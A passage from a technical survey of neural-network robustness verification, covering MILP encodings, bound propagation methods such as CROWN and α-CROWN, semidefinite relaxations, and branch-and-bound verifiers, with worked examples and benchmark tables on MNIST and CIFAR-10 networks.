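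This was easier than one would expect from the ReLU count, because on an average image only 1,906 ReLUs, fewer than 2 per cent, needed a 0-or-1 variable. The rest were provably stable. The table compares this network with five MNIST networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified at a radius of 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (average) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
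| Residual, CIFAR-10 | certified | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | certified | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | certified | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | adversarial | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |

Certified training minimises a bound on the worst-case loss, while adversarial training uses images produced by an attack. The two small convolutional networks have identical layers, but the adversarially trained one took almost 40 times as long to verify. The slowest network to verify has only 500 ReLUs, but about 60 per cent of them were unstable, and the bounds ruled out no rival classes in advance. Its true average verification time is higher than the reported figure, because 16 per cent of its images reached the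 time limit.

The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully explain the times either. The residual network has the most, but at least half of its images needed no branching because the initial bounds were tight enough. It also misclassifies 73 per cent of unaltered test images, and its verified accuracy is about 22 per cent. All six networks were trained to be robust, which Tjeng and colleagues believe also makes more ReLUs stable, so these times are weak evidence of how long it would take to verify networks with ordinary training.

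Removing weights can also speed up verification. In the 500-ReLU network, Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 per cent of the hidden layer's weights and the smallest quarter of the output layer's weights to zero. The average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, while the test error rose from 4.18 to 4.22 per cent.

For the small convolutional network with certified training and the 400-ReLU network, verifying the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images took about 10 hours on eight processor cores. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the same order of magnitude as the time to train each network on one GPU. However, a GPU can do far more arithmetic in an hour than eight cores can. The verification time also covers 10,000 images, so verifying a single image took a tiny fraction of the training time. For the small convolutional network with adversarial training, the same test set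 would take about 16 days at the average time in the table.

The choice of solver also affects verification time. On the small convolutional network with certified training, Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds per image, while the free solvers Cbc and GLPK took 19 and 36 seconds. König (2025) found in *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification* that automatically tuning an MILP solver's settings and running several differently tuned copies in parallel substantially reduced running times and solved more instances within the same time limit.

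### Making use of the convolutional structure

Cnn-Abs, by Ostrovsky and colleagues, simplifies a convolutional network before the solver starts by disconnecting neurons at the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. After a false counterexample, it first reconnects the neurons that seem most important, such as those with the highest average values on test images of the same class.

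Ostrovsky and colleagues combined Cnn-Abs with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, and compared it with Marabou alone on three MNIST networks with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. On queries that both solved, Cnn-Abs reduced the average running time by 15.7 per cent and the median by 24.6 per cent. It also solved 13 per cent more queries within the one-hour limit. Almost all the benefit came from robust images, for which a much smaller network was often enough to prove robustness. When there was a real counterexample, Cnn-Abs often had to restore the whole network. Both tools failed to solve 325 of the 900 queries, even though each query covered only one rival class. The gain is useful but too small to make verifying much larger networks practical.

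Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, avoid unrolling the convolution at all. Their method computes the set of all outputs that the network can produce from the input set. It represents each set of images as an ImageStar, the image version of an earlier representation called a star set:

x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ

Here c is an image called the anchor, v₁ to vₘ are images called generators, and the numbers α₁ to αₘ must satisfy linear constraints. For example, if one pixel of a photograph can change by up to 2, then c is the photograph, v₁ is an image with a 1 at that pixel and zeros elsewhere, and α₁ lies between −2 and 2.

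Because convolution is linear, it can act on each of these images separately. The tool applies the layer to the anchor with the bias and to each generator without it, and the result is another ImageStar with the same constraints on the αs. The linear layers therefore take about (m + 1) × F, which is small if only a few pixels can change. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change independently, the set needs 3,072 generators. After the example layer, these contain about 100 million numbers, as many as the full table of coefficients.

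ReLUs and max pooling still create separate cases. Suppose a pooling block contains 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The largest number is 4 + α if α is at least −1, and 3 otherwise, so the exact method splits the set into two ImageStars. In the worst case, every 2-by-2 block multiplies the number of sets by four. A faster, approximate method, which is sound but not complete, keeps a single set and adds a new variable β for the maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

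The tool must also find which numbers in a block could be the largest. Computing their exact ranges requires solving linear programs, which Tran and colleagues estimate would take about 10 hours for a 224-by-224 grid with 32 channels, even at 0.01 seconds per program. They therefore start with rough ranges, which rule out most candidates, and solve linear programs only for the rest.

Tran and colleagues built ImageStars into a tool called NNV and used it to verify robustness properties of VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters according to the paper *NNV* (2020). But the input sets were small and came from known attacks, so the result does not show that NNV can prove robustness against every change within a given radius on networks of this size.

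The tool nnenum also uses ImageStars and combines them with several levels of approximation. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV's 2025 competition entry first searches for counterexamples, then tries approximate sets, and uses the exact method only if these fail. In the 2026 competition, NNV finished fifth and nnenum eleventh.

### When an exact solver is still the right choice

Exact solvers are still useful for small networks. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, relies mainly on GPU bound propagation and specialised branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it can also use the MILP encoding for smaller networks, with l and u taken from its own optimised bounds. This combination makes sense because finding the bounds took almost all of the time in Tjeng and colleagues' fastest setup, and a GPU can compute good bounds quickly.

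A MILP solver is also a good choice when the exact answer matters. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues compared the size of the smallest change that causes a misclassification with the lower bounds from the incomplete verifiers of the time. When they measured size by the largest change to any pixel, the best bound was less than half the true value. For example, if a network was robust up to a radius of 0.1, those verifiers could prove it robust only up to a radius below 0.05.

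Exact solvers can also measure how many errors an attack misses. On a small convolutional network with certified training, at a perturbation radius of 0.4, projected gradient descent found errors on 39 per cent of the test images, while the exact solver showed that the true figure was 49 per cent.

General solvers also accept any linear constraint on the input. Ehlers used this to model smooth stains on paper, requiring the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by no more than 5 per cent. Planet proved in nine minutes that no such stain could make the network classify his image of a 3 as a 4. A MILP solver minimising the margin can sometimes stop early, because its lower bound is valid throughout the search and the property is proved as soon as that bound is above zero.

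## Computing bounds on the output by relaxation

An incomplete verifier relies on a single lower bound on the margin, without the case-by-case search of an exact solver. The amount of computation it needs is therefore fairly predictable, because it depends mainly on the network and much less on how close the image is to being misclassified. The methods below differ in how tight their bounds are and in how much computation they need, which ranges from about two forward passes to tens of thousands.

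### Interval bounds

The cheapest method keeps one range of possible values for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A convolutional or fully connected layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

new μ = Wμ + b  
new r = |W|r

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. The first line is an ordinary forward pass through the layer, and the second takes the same amount of arithmetic, so the whole calculation costs about 2F. At a ReLU, the method converts the range to its two ends, l and u, replaces any negative end by zero, and converts back.

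In the small problem from the first section, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁ and x₂ each have centre 0 and radius 1, the input to each ReLU has centre 0 and radius 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5, so the property holds, but the method fails to prove it because the bound assumes both ReLUs can output 2 at once. The first outputs 2 only at (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1).

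This error grows with depth. In the example layer with 32 three-by-three filters, a radius of 2/255 per pixel became a radius of about 0.021 at each ReLU's input. A second layer of the same kind has 288 weights per neuron. If their absolute values average 0.05, the radius can grow by another factor of 14, to about 0.3. In the real network, many of these changes would cancel out, but interval arithmetic adds them as if they all had the same sign.

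Gowal and colleagues remove one source of looseness, with almost no extra computation, by merging the last layer with the property being verified. Suppose the correct class scores 3h and the rival scores 2h, where h is a neuron between 0 and 1. Bounding the two scores separately gives ranges of 0 to 3 and 0 to 2, so the lower bound on the margin is −2. Merging simplifies the margin to h, which gives the true minimum of 0. Even with this improvement, interval bounds are usually too weak for ordinarily trained networks, although a network can be trained to make them tight.

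### Replacing each ReLU by two lines

Linear bounds keep track of the fact that different neurons depend on the same pixels. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method of this kind called CROWN. For a ReLU with input z and output y, it uses one line above the function and one below:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

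The upper line is the top side of the triangle that Planet uses. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. A slope of 1 leaves less space between the lower line and the ReLU if u is larger than |l|, and a slope of 0 leaves less if u is smaller than |l|. A stable ReLU needs no approximation.

CROWN starts at the margin and works backwards. It replaces each ReLU output with the lower of its two lines if the output has a positive coefficient in the margin, and with the upper line if the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the layer's weights to express the result in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only pixel values are left.

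In the small problem, both coefficients are −1, so CROWN uses the upper lines. With l = −2 and u = 2, each upper line is z/2 + 1, and the margin is at least

2.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, which would not happen with interval arithmetic. The lowest value of 0.5 − x₁ on the square is −0.5, so this method fails too. However, it gets the same bound as the linear program in the previous section without running a solver.

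The last step is just as simple for a real image. If the final expression is a·x + b, where a holds one coefficient per pixel value, its minimum over all images within ε of x₀ is

a·x₀ + b − ε × (sum of the absolute values of a)

Several other verifiers use the same idea. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that earlier verifiers, including Fast-Lin and DeepZ, give the upper and lower lines the same slope, while CROWN and DeepPoly let the slopes differ and get better results. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN could prove robustness up to a radius as much as 26 per cent larger than Fast-Lin, with similar running times.

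### The cost of linear bounds

One backward substitution from the margin to the pixels takes about as much computation as a forward pass, F, because it uses each weight equally often. Repeating it for all nine rival classes takes about 9F. But the upper lines depend on the bounds l and u for every ReLU, and CROWN computes these by running the same kind of substitution from every neuron in the earlier layers, once for each bound.

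Take the small convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs from the previous section. Its first layer has 3,136 ReLUs, its second has 1,568, and a fully connected layer has the remaining 100. A forward pass takes about 610,000 multiplications. The rough costs are:

- first layer: less than 1F, because interval arithmetic is exact there
- second layer: 258F for 1,568 neurons, each with two substitutions through the first layer
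- fully connected layer: 148F for 100 neurons, each with two substitutions through both convolutional layers
- margins: 9F

The total computation is about 415F, as much as an attack of about 200 steps. Almost all of it is used to compute the bounds on intermediate neurons. A method that gives both lines the same slope can get the lower and upper bounds from a single substitution, which nearly halves the computation.

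Doubling the width of every layer makes each substitution take more computation and doubles the number of substitutions, so the total computation measured in F also rises. Linear bounds still take much less computation than an exact solver. Zhang and colleagues computed them for a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

### Convolutions on a GPU

Substituting backwards through a convolutional layer is the same operation that training uses to pass gradients back to the previous layer, and GPU software already does this quickly. The substitutions for different neurons in a layer don't depend on one another, so a GPU can process them together, as it does with a batch of images during training. Kaulen and colleagues describe two verifiers that work this way, α,β-CROWN and CORA. CORA passes batches of zonotopes (the sets produced by lines of equal slope)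 through the network.

A GPU can also skip most of the coefficients. In two consecutive layers with 32 three-by-three filters each, a neuron in the second layer takes input from only 288 of the 32,768 ReLUs in the first, so its other coefficients are zero. If the verifier stores them anyway, bounding the whole second layer takes about 5,600F, where F covers these two layers, and one full set of coefficients takes up about 4 gigabytes. Storing and multiplying only the 288 relevant coefficients per neuron reduces the computation to about 50F and the memory to about 40 megabytes.

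The saving shrinks in deeper layers because each neuron there depends on a larger part of the image. It disappears at fully connected layers, where every neuron can depend on everything before it. But these layers usually have far fewer neurons, so they require fewer substitutions.

### Tuning the slopes

A fixed rule for choosing α can give a poor bound. Suppose the margin is ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 0. With the lower line αx, the margin is at least (α − ½)x, which has a minimum of −|α − ½|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.5, whereas a slope of ½ gives 0.

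α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent. It computes the bound, works out how the bound would change with each slope, moves the slopes a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. In the example, starting at α = 1 and moving by 0.1 at a time, it reaches the best slope in five steps. It can stop at any point, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

This is a small training run that adjusts the slopes instead of the weights. Each step takes about twice as much computation as computing the bound once, because it also needs the gradient. For the small MNIST network, tuning only the slopes used for the nine margins would take about 18F per step, or 1,800F for 100 steps. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN also tunes the bounds on the intermediate layers. If it recomputed all of them at every step, 100 steps would take about 83,000F. One epoch of training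 on the 60,000 MNIST images takes 180,000F, so bounding the output for a single image this way would take nearly half as much computation as an epoch.

Tuning the slopes doesn't improve the bound for the small problem, so α-CROWN still gives −0.5. The margin subtracts both ReLUs, so the bound uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed.

### Max pooling

Interval arithmetic handles max pooling easily, since the largest number in a block lies between the largest lower bound and the largest upper bound. Linear bounds are harder because the output depends on several numbers at once. Planet's upper bound on the maximum of the numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, with lower bounds l₁, l₂ and so on, is

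maximum ≤ (largest lower bound) + (z₁ − l₁) + (z₂ − l₂) + …

If a block has four numbers between 0 and 1, this expression can reach 4, although their maximum never exceeds 1. Salman and colleagues note that, unlike Planet's triangle for a ReLU, this is not the tightest possible convex relaxation.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPM*, avoid the problem by rewriting max pooling as a chain of ReLUs. The larger of two numbers a and b is

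b + ReLU(a − b)

so a verifier can compare the numbers in a block one at a time and keep the largest so far. For the block 1, 3, 2, 0, this running maximum is 1, 3, 3, 3. A two-by-two block needs three ReLUs of this kind, plus a comparison with zero that is settled in advance because the numbers are already ReLU outputs. Pooling after the example layer would add 24,576 ReLUs to the 32,768 already there.

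Running a backward substitution for each of these extra ReLUs would be very slow. CAPM instead gets the range of a − b by subtracting the range of b from that of a, which is fast but ignores any dependence between a and b. Bai and colleagues give its running time as O(W²NK), where W is the width of the widest layer, N is the number of neurons and K is the size of the pooling block. The method that CAPM extends takes O(W²N) without pooling.

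The tests compared CAPM with DeepZ, DeepPoly and PRIMA, a verifier that considers several neurons together, using 100 images per network and a 14-core processor. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, which had about 2.5 million parameters, CAPM verified 98 per cent of the correctly classified images at a radius of 0.0006, compared with 76 per cent for PRIMA, 73 per cent for DeepPoly and 8 per cent for DeepZ. It was about 40 times as fast as PRIMA, 20 times as fast as DeepPoly and twice as fast as DeepZ. PRIMA took 6.5 days for the 100 images and DeepPoly took three days, so CAPM must have needed just under four hours, or more than two minutes per image. The radius of 0.0006 is far smaller than the 2/255 (about 0.008) commonly used for CIFAR-10.

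The advantage was less clear on MNIST. On the largest network there, CAPM verified 73 per cent of the images and took 338 seconds per image. DeepPoly and PRIMA both verified 86 per cent but took about 1,500 and 5,600 seconds. DeepZ took only 120 seconds but verified none of the images. CAPM also verified far more images than α,β-CROWN, but this comparison is unfair because Bai and colleagues counted an image as unverified whenever α,β-CROWN needed to split cases. They did so because splitting took more than five minutes per image or over 13 gigabytes of GPU memory. They had also set α,β-CROWN to treat convolutions as full matrices, which may explain part of the memory use.

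### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

By 2019, researchers had proposed many fast verifiers based on lines or triangles around each ReLU. Salman and colleagues showed that they all approximate a single linear program, which uses the full triangle for every unstable ReLU and the tightest l and u that such triangles can give. No verifier of this type can produce a better bound than that program. Salman and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that work on the dual, a second optimisation problem derived from the original.

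They then measured how far the limit was from the true value. Their program, LP-ALL, solves two linear programs for every neuron to find its range, and one more for each incorrect class. They compared it with a fast method similar to CROWN, with projected gradient descent, and with Tjeng and colleagues' exact MILP verifier, which they ran for up to an hour per image. Solving the linear programs took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

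The table shows some of the results for a small fully connected MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The last three columns give the share of test images that each method failed to prove robust, including those that the network misclassifies without any attack.

| Training | Radius | Known errors | Unproved by MILP | Unproved by LP-ALL | Unproved by fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
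| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20% | 49% | 66% | 76% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16% | 34% | 62% | 71% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14% | 14% | 17% | 18% |

On the adversarially trained network, LP-ALL, the best possible relaxation, left 62 per cent of the images unproved. The exact verifier showed that at least 27 of those percentage points were due to the relaxation rather than real errors. LP-ALL improved on the fast method by about 10 percentage points, a small gain for so much computation. The gap was much smaller with certified training, because that training had already made the network suitable for this kind of bound.

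Salman and colleagues also used ten images per dataset to estimate the largest radius at which each network, including convolutional ones, is robust. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the radius that the relaxations could prove was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest radius at which the attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times smaller. The attack may have missed counterexamples, which would explain part of this gap, but the comparison with MILP suggests that the relaxations account for much of it. Untrained networks with random weights had similar gaps, so training is not the only cause.

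α-CROWN is a later method, but it also relaxes each ReLU separately, so the limit applies to it as well. More gradient steps can bring its bound closer to that of LP-ALL but not beyond it.

### Tighter relaxations

The limit applies only if the relaxation describes a ReLU by its total input z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) avoids it by using the separate terms that add up to z, while still relaxing one neuron at a time. In the small problem, the upper line for ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. But x₁ is at most 1, so the output also can't exceed 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) can't exceed 1 − x₂. The two outputs therefore add up to at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, its true minimum.

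A neuron with 288 inputs in a convolutional layer has a huge number of such inequalities, so the difficulty is finding the useful ones quickly. The paper gives a routine for this and two verifiers that use it. The faster verifier proved more than the best possible method under the old limit.

Another way to overcome the limit is to relax several neurons together, as PRIMA does. In the small problem, the two ReLU outputs always add up to at most x₁ + 1, but the separate upper lines only bound their sum by x₁ + 2. The joint inequality is enough to get the exact minimum of 0.5. But there are very many groups of neurons to choose from, and relaxing them together can take a lot of computation, as PRIMA's running times in the max-pooling experiments show.

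### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations connect all the neurons through products of their values. An exact description of a ReLU is

y ≥ 0  
y ≥ z  
y × (y − z) = 0

The last line makes the problem non-convex. The relaxation replaces every product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a square matrix. It then requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, so the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, written with the new variables, cannot be negative.

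This is enough to prove the property in the small problem. Write s for the sum of the two ReLU outputs and d for their difference. Adding up the last line for both ReLUs gives

s²/2 + d²/2 = x₁s + x₂d

The square of x₂ − d can't be negative, so x₂d − d²/2 is at most x₂²/2, which is at most ½. Since x₁ is at most 1, it follows that s²/2 − s ≤ ½, and so s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The margin is therefore at least about 0.09. This bound is below the true minimum of 0.5 but positive, whereas intervals gave −1.5 and linear bounds gave −0.5.

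This method takes a lot of compute because its matrix is large. For the small MNIST network, the matrix has a row and a column for each of the 784 pixels and 4,804 ReLUs, or about 31 million entries. A standard solver factorises matrices of this size at every step, and a single factorisation takes tens of thousands of F.

Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming*, developed a solver that avoids storing the matrix. It only needs to multiply the matrix by a vector, which it can do by passing the vector forwards and backwards through the network's layers. Each step then takes a few passes and runs well on a GPU, although the solver may need many steps. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, still consider semidefinite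 methods too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, even with such improvements. They say linear bound propagation, by contrast, scales to millions of neurons.

### SDP-CROWN and its successor

SDP-CROWN (2025) is a compromise that uses semidefinite relaxations to derive better lines for each layer, then substitutes backwards through the network as CROWN does. It is designed for perturbations limited over the whole image, so that the squares of all the pixel changes add up to at most ρ², where ρ is the perturbation radius. The input set is then a ball instead of a box.

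Linear bounds are weak when the input set is a ball because they enclose it in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, or about 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values. SDP-CROWN also keeps an ellipsoid around the possible inputs to each layer's ReLUs, so its linear bounds don't have to hold in the far corners of the box.

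However, the axes of this ellipsoid always line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 0.9x₂, where the point (x₁, x₂) lies in a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. Their values differ by at most 0.1, so the possible pairs form a thin, slanted ellipse. Any axis-aligned ellipse that contains these pairs also contains pairs that differ by more than 2.7. SDP-CROWN therefore works best on networks whose training limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input.

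Chiu and colleagues' version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the slanted shape by storing the layer's weights together with the set they act on. Using the shape exactly would require solving a large semidefinite program at every step, so they use a simpler condition on the sizes of the matrix entries instead. This condition is stricter but still guarantees a valid bound.

Convolutions greatly reduce the computation needed to check this condition. Two pixel values interact only if some filter covers both, so with 3-by-3 filters each value interacts only with values in the 5-by-5 patch around it. For a colour image, each row of the matrix therefore has at most 75 non-zero entries instead of 3,072, and the GPU program computes only those.

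The table gives the verified accuracy and average time per image for five convolutional networks. The attack column gives the share of images that each network still classified correctly under projected gradient descent, so no sound verifier can verify a larger share.

| Network and training | ReLUs | ρ | Attack | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 4,804 | 0.15 | 98% | 3% (2.3 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) |
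| MNIST, adversarial | 4,804 | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% (2.5 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6,244 | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% (2.3 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 6,244 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% (2.5 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) |
| CIFAR-10, limited stretching | 62,464 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 2.5% (11.1 s) | 63.5% (38.5 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) |

On the four smaller networks, the new method took two to ten times as long as α-CROWN and verified far more images. It also verified more than β-CROWN and BICCOS, which add branch and bound to linear bounds. Neither verified more than 30.5 per cent of the images on any of the four networks, even with up to 150 seconds per image.

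The largest network has ten times as many ReLUs as the other CIFAR-10 networks, but it was one of the easier ones to verify. Training kept its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input, to about 5. The estimated constant for the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training is 325. On the large network, even the original SDP-CROWN came within 9 percentage points of the attack result.

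These results are weak evidence about the per-pixel perturbations in the previous sections, for which linear bounds work much better. The radii are also not comparable. A limit of 8/255 on the whole image allows one pixel value to change by 8/255 only if all the others stay the same, whereas a per-pixel limit of 8/255 lets all 3,072 values change by that much at once. The affine-image method supports only ReLU networks, and none of the networks that Chiu and colleagues tested has pooling layers.

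## Branch and bound: splitting the problem until every part is proved

Linear bounds take little computation, but they often fail to prove a true property. Branch and bound makes them complete by splitting the problem into subproblems and bounding each one separately. MILP solvers also use branch and bound, but they solve a linear program for every subproblem. The verifiers in this section instead mostly use bound propagation, which a GPU can run on many subproblems at once.

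### The procedure

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, studied three verifiers of this kind: α,β-CROWN, Oval and VeriNet. They differ in detail, but all follow roughly the same steps:

1. Attack the network. If the attack finds a counterexample, the property is false and the verifier stops.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If it is positive, the property holds.
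3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and split the problem into two subproblems, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.
4. Bound both subproblems. The bounds tend to be tighter than before, because a ReLU with a fixed state needs no approximation.
5. Discard every subproblem with a positive bound and return to step 3 with the others.

The verifier has proved the property once no subproblems are left. If it runs long enough, it fixes every unstable ReLU in the remaining subproblems, and a linear program can then settle each subproblem exactly.

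On the small problem from the first section, the verifier goes through the same five cases as the MILP solver, but without solving any linear programs. The margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. For each subproblem, the table shows the linear function that bounds the margin and that function's lowest value on the square.

| Subproblem | Margin is at least | Lowest value |
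|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| First ReLU off | 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 | 0.5 |
| First ReLU on | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5 |
| First on, second off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The three final cases each have a bound of 0.5, so the property holds.

The subproblems use the same weights and differ only in which ReLUs have a fixed state, so a GPU can process them as a batch. α,β-CROWN and Oval do this, while VeriNet distributes the subproblems over CPU cores and checks them with a linear-programming solver.

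A verifier can also split the input set, for example into images where a certain pixel is darker than some value and images where it is lighter. This works well for a controller with a few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, and splitting each input's range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² subproblems. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split ReLUs instead.

### How β-CROWN uses the splits

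Fixing the state of a ReLU also restricts the network's input. If the ReLU is on, its own input z can't be negative, so the verifier should ignore all images for which z is negative. Ordinary bound propagation doesn't use this restriction.

The small problem didn't need this restriction, but the one-ReLU example from the previous section does. Its margin is ReLU(x) − x/2, with x between −1 and 1, and its true minimum is 0. With the ReLU on, the margin is x/2, and its lowest value over the whole range is −0.5, at x = −1. But the ReLU is off at x = −1, so that point doesn't belong to the subproblem. With the ReLU off, the margin is −x/2, and its lowest value is again −0.5, at x = 1, so splitting without the restriction doesn't improve the bound.

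β-CROWN solves this by adding a term for each split. With the ReLU on, it subtracts βx from the margin, where β is a number that is at least zero. Since x is never negative in this subproblem, subtracting βx can only lower the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

margin ≥ x/2 − βx

The lowest value of the right-hand side for x between −1 and 1 is −|½ − β|. Setting β to ½ raises the bound from −0.5 to 0, the true minimum.

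In a real network, the split ReLU is usually in a hidden layer. The verifier adds the β term when its backward substitution reaches that layer, then carries it back to the pixels with the other terms. Each split has its own β, which the verifier tunes by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

The extra terms add very little computation, so one tuning step still takes about 2F for each rival class, as in the previous section. If only one rival class is left and the verifier runs 20 steps, a subproblem needs about 40F.

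This figure assumes that the verifier doesn't recompute the bounds on the intermediate neurons, which would take about 415F for the small MNIST network even without tuning. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) notes that existing verifiers generally keep the intermediate bounds from the start of the run for this reason. But the lines around each unstable ReLU then stay as loose as they were at the start, even after many splits.

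### Why the number of subproblems grows so quickly

Each split replaces one subproblem with two. If every path through the tree needs d splits, the tree ends in 2^d subproblems, and the verifier has to compute 2^(d+1) − 1 bounds in total. Suppose that a GPU can bound 1,000 subproblems per second:

| Splits needed on every path | Bounds to compute | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,047 | 2 seconds |
| 20 | 2.1 million | 35 minutes |
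| 30 | 2.1 billion | 25 days |

Real trees are less regular, because some branches finish early, as one did in the small problem. But doubling the time limit, or using a GPU twice as fast, still allows only about one more split per path.

Small improvements in the bounds can therefore greatly reduce the verifier's work. Suppose the first bound is −0.95 and each split raises it by 0.1. The verifier needs ten splits on every path, so it must compute 2,047 bounds. If each split raised the bound by 0.2, five splits would be enough, and the verifier would compute only 63 bounds. It could use up to 32 times as much computation on each subproblem and still finish sooner.

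### Choosing which ReLU to split

A poor choice of ReLU produces two subproblems that are about as hard as the original. The verifier can estimate the benefit of a split from the looseness of the upper line. At z = 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the line allows up to

−u × l/(u − l)

For a ReLU with l = −2 and u = 2, this is 1. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, it is only about 0.1, so fixing that ReLU would remove much less error. The verifier can multiply this value by the ReLU's coefficient in the margin to get a rough score, and can do so for every unstable ReLU at once.

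The most reliable way to compare splits is to try each one and compute the resulting bounds, but this takes too much computation if there are hundreds of candidates. Filtered smart branching instead selects a shortlist using a score that takes little computation, then computes a quick bound for each candidate on the shortlist and splits the ReLU with the best result.

### Shrinking the subproblems

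Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, tightens the intermediate bounds without recomputing them from scratch. It uses linear constraints that the verifier already has. Some come from the splits, and others come from the bound on the margin, because a counterexample can exist only where that bound is zero or negative.

This is enough to solve the small problem without splitting any ReLU. The first linear bound on the margin is 0.5 − x₁, which is positive whenever x₁ is below 0.5. A counterexample would therefore need x₁ to be at least 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the square. On the remaining part, the input to each ReLU ranges from −0.5 to 2 instead of from −2 to 2. The upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, so the margin is at least

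2.5 − 0.8(x₁ + x₂) − 0.4 − 0.8(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁

This is at least 0.1, so the property holds after two bounds instead of five.

Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping because it always keeps the input set as a box. For each constraint, a simple formula gives the new range of every pixel, and the arithmetic grows in proportion to the number of pixels. The verifier then applies its stored linear bounds for each neuron to the smaller box. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, they report that this can take 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for recomputing all the bounds.

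Complete clipping uses the constraint directly when computing a bound, so it gives tighter bounds. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, a constraint requires x₁ + x₂ to be at least 1, and the verifier is computing a lower bound on x₁ + 2x₂. Without the constraint, the bound is −3. Relaxed clipping shrinks both ranges to between 0 and 1, which raises the bound to 0. Complete clipping finds the true minimum of 1, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

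With a single constraint, this problem is a linear program that reduces to finding the best value of one multiplier β. That value is always either zero or a point where some pixel's coefficient changes sign, so the verifier can sort these points and pick the right one. With several constraints, the verifier adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for similar accuracy, even when limited to ten simplex steps.

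In the best case, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by 96 per cent, making the tree 25 times smaller. This is equivalent to removing between four and five splits from every path. The reduction depends strongly on the problem. The method's developers state, in Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, that it cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks used to prove that a control system is stable. Those networks are very different from image classifiers.

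### Cutting planes and learned clauses

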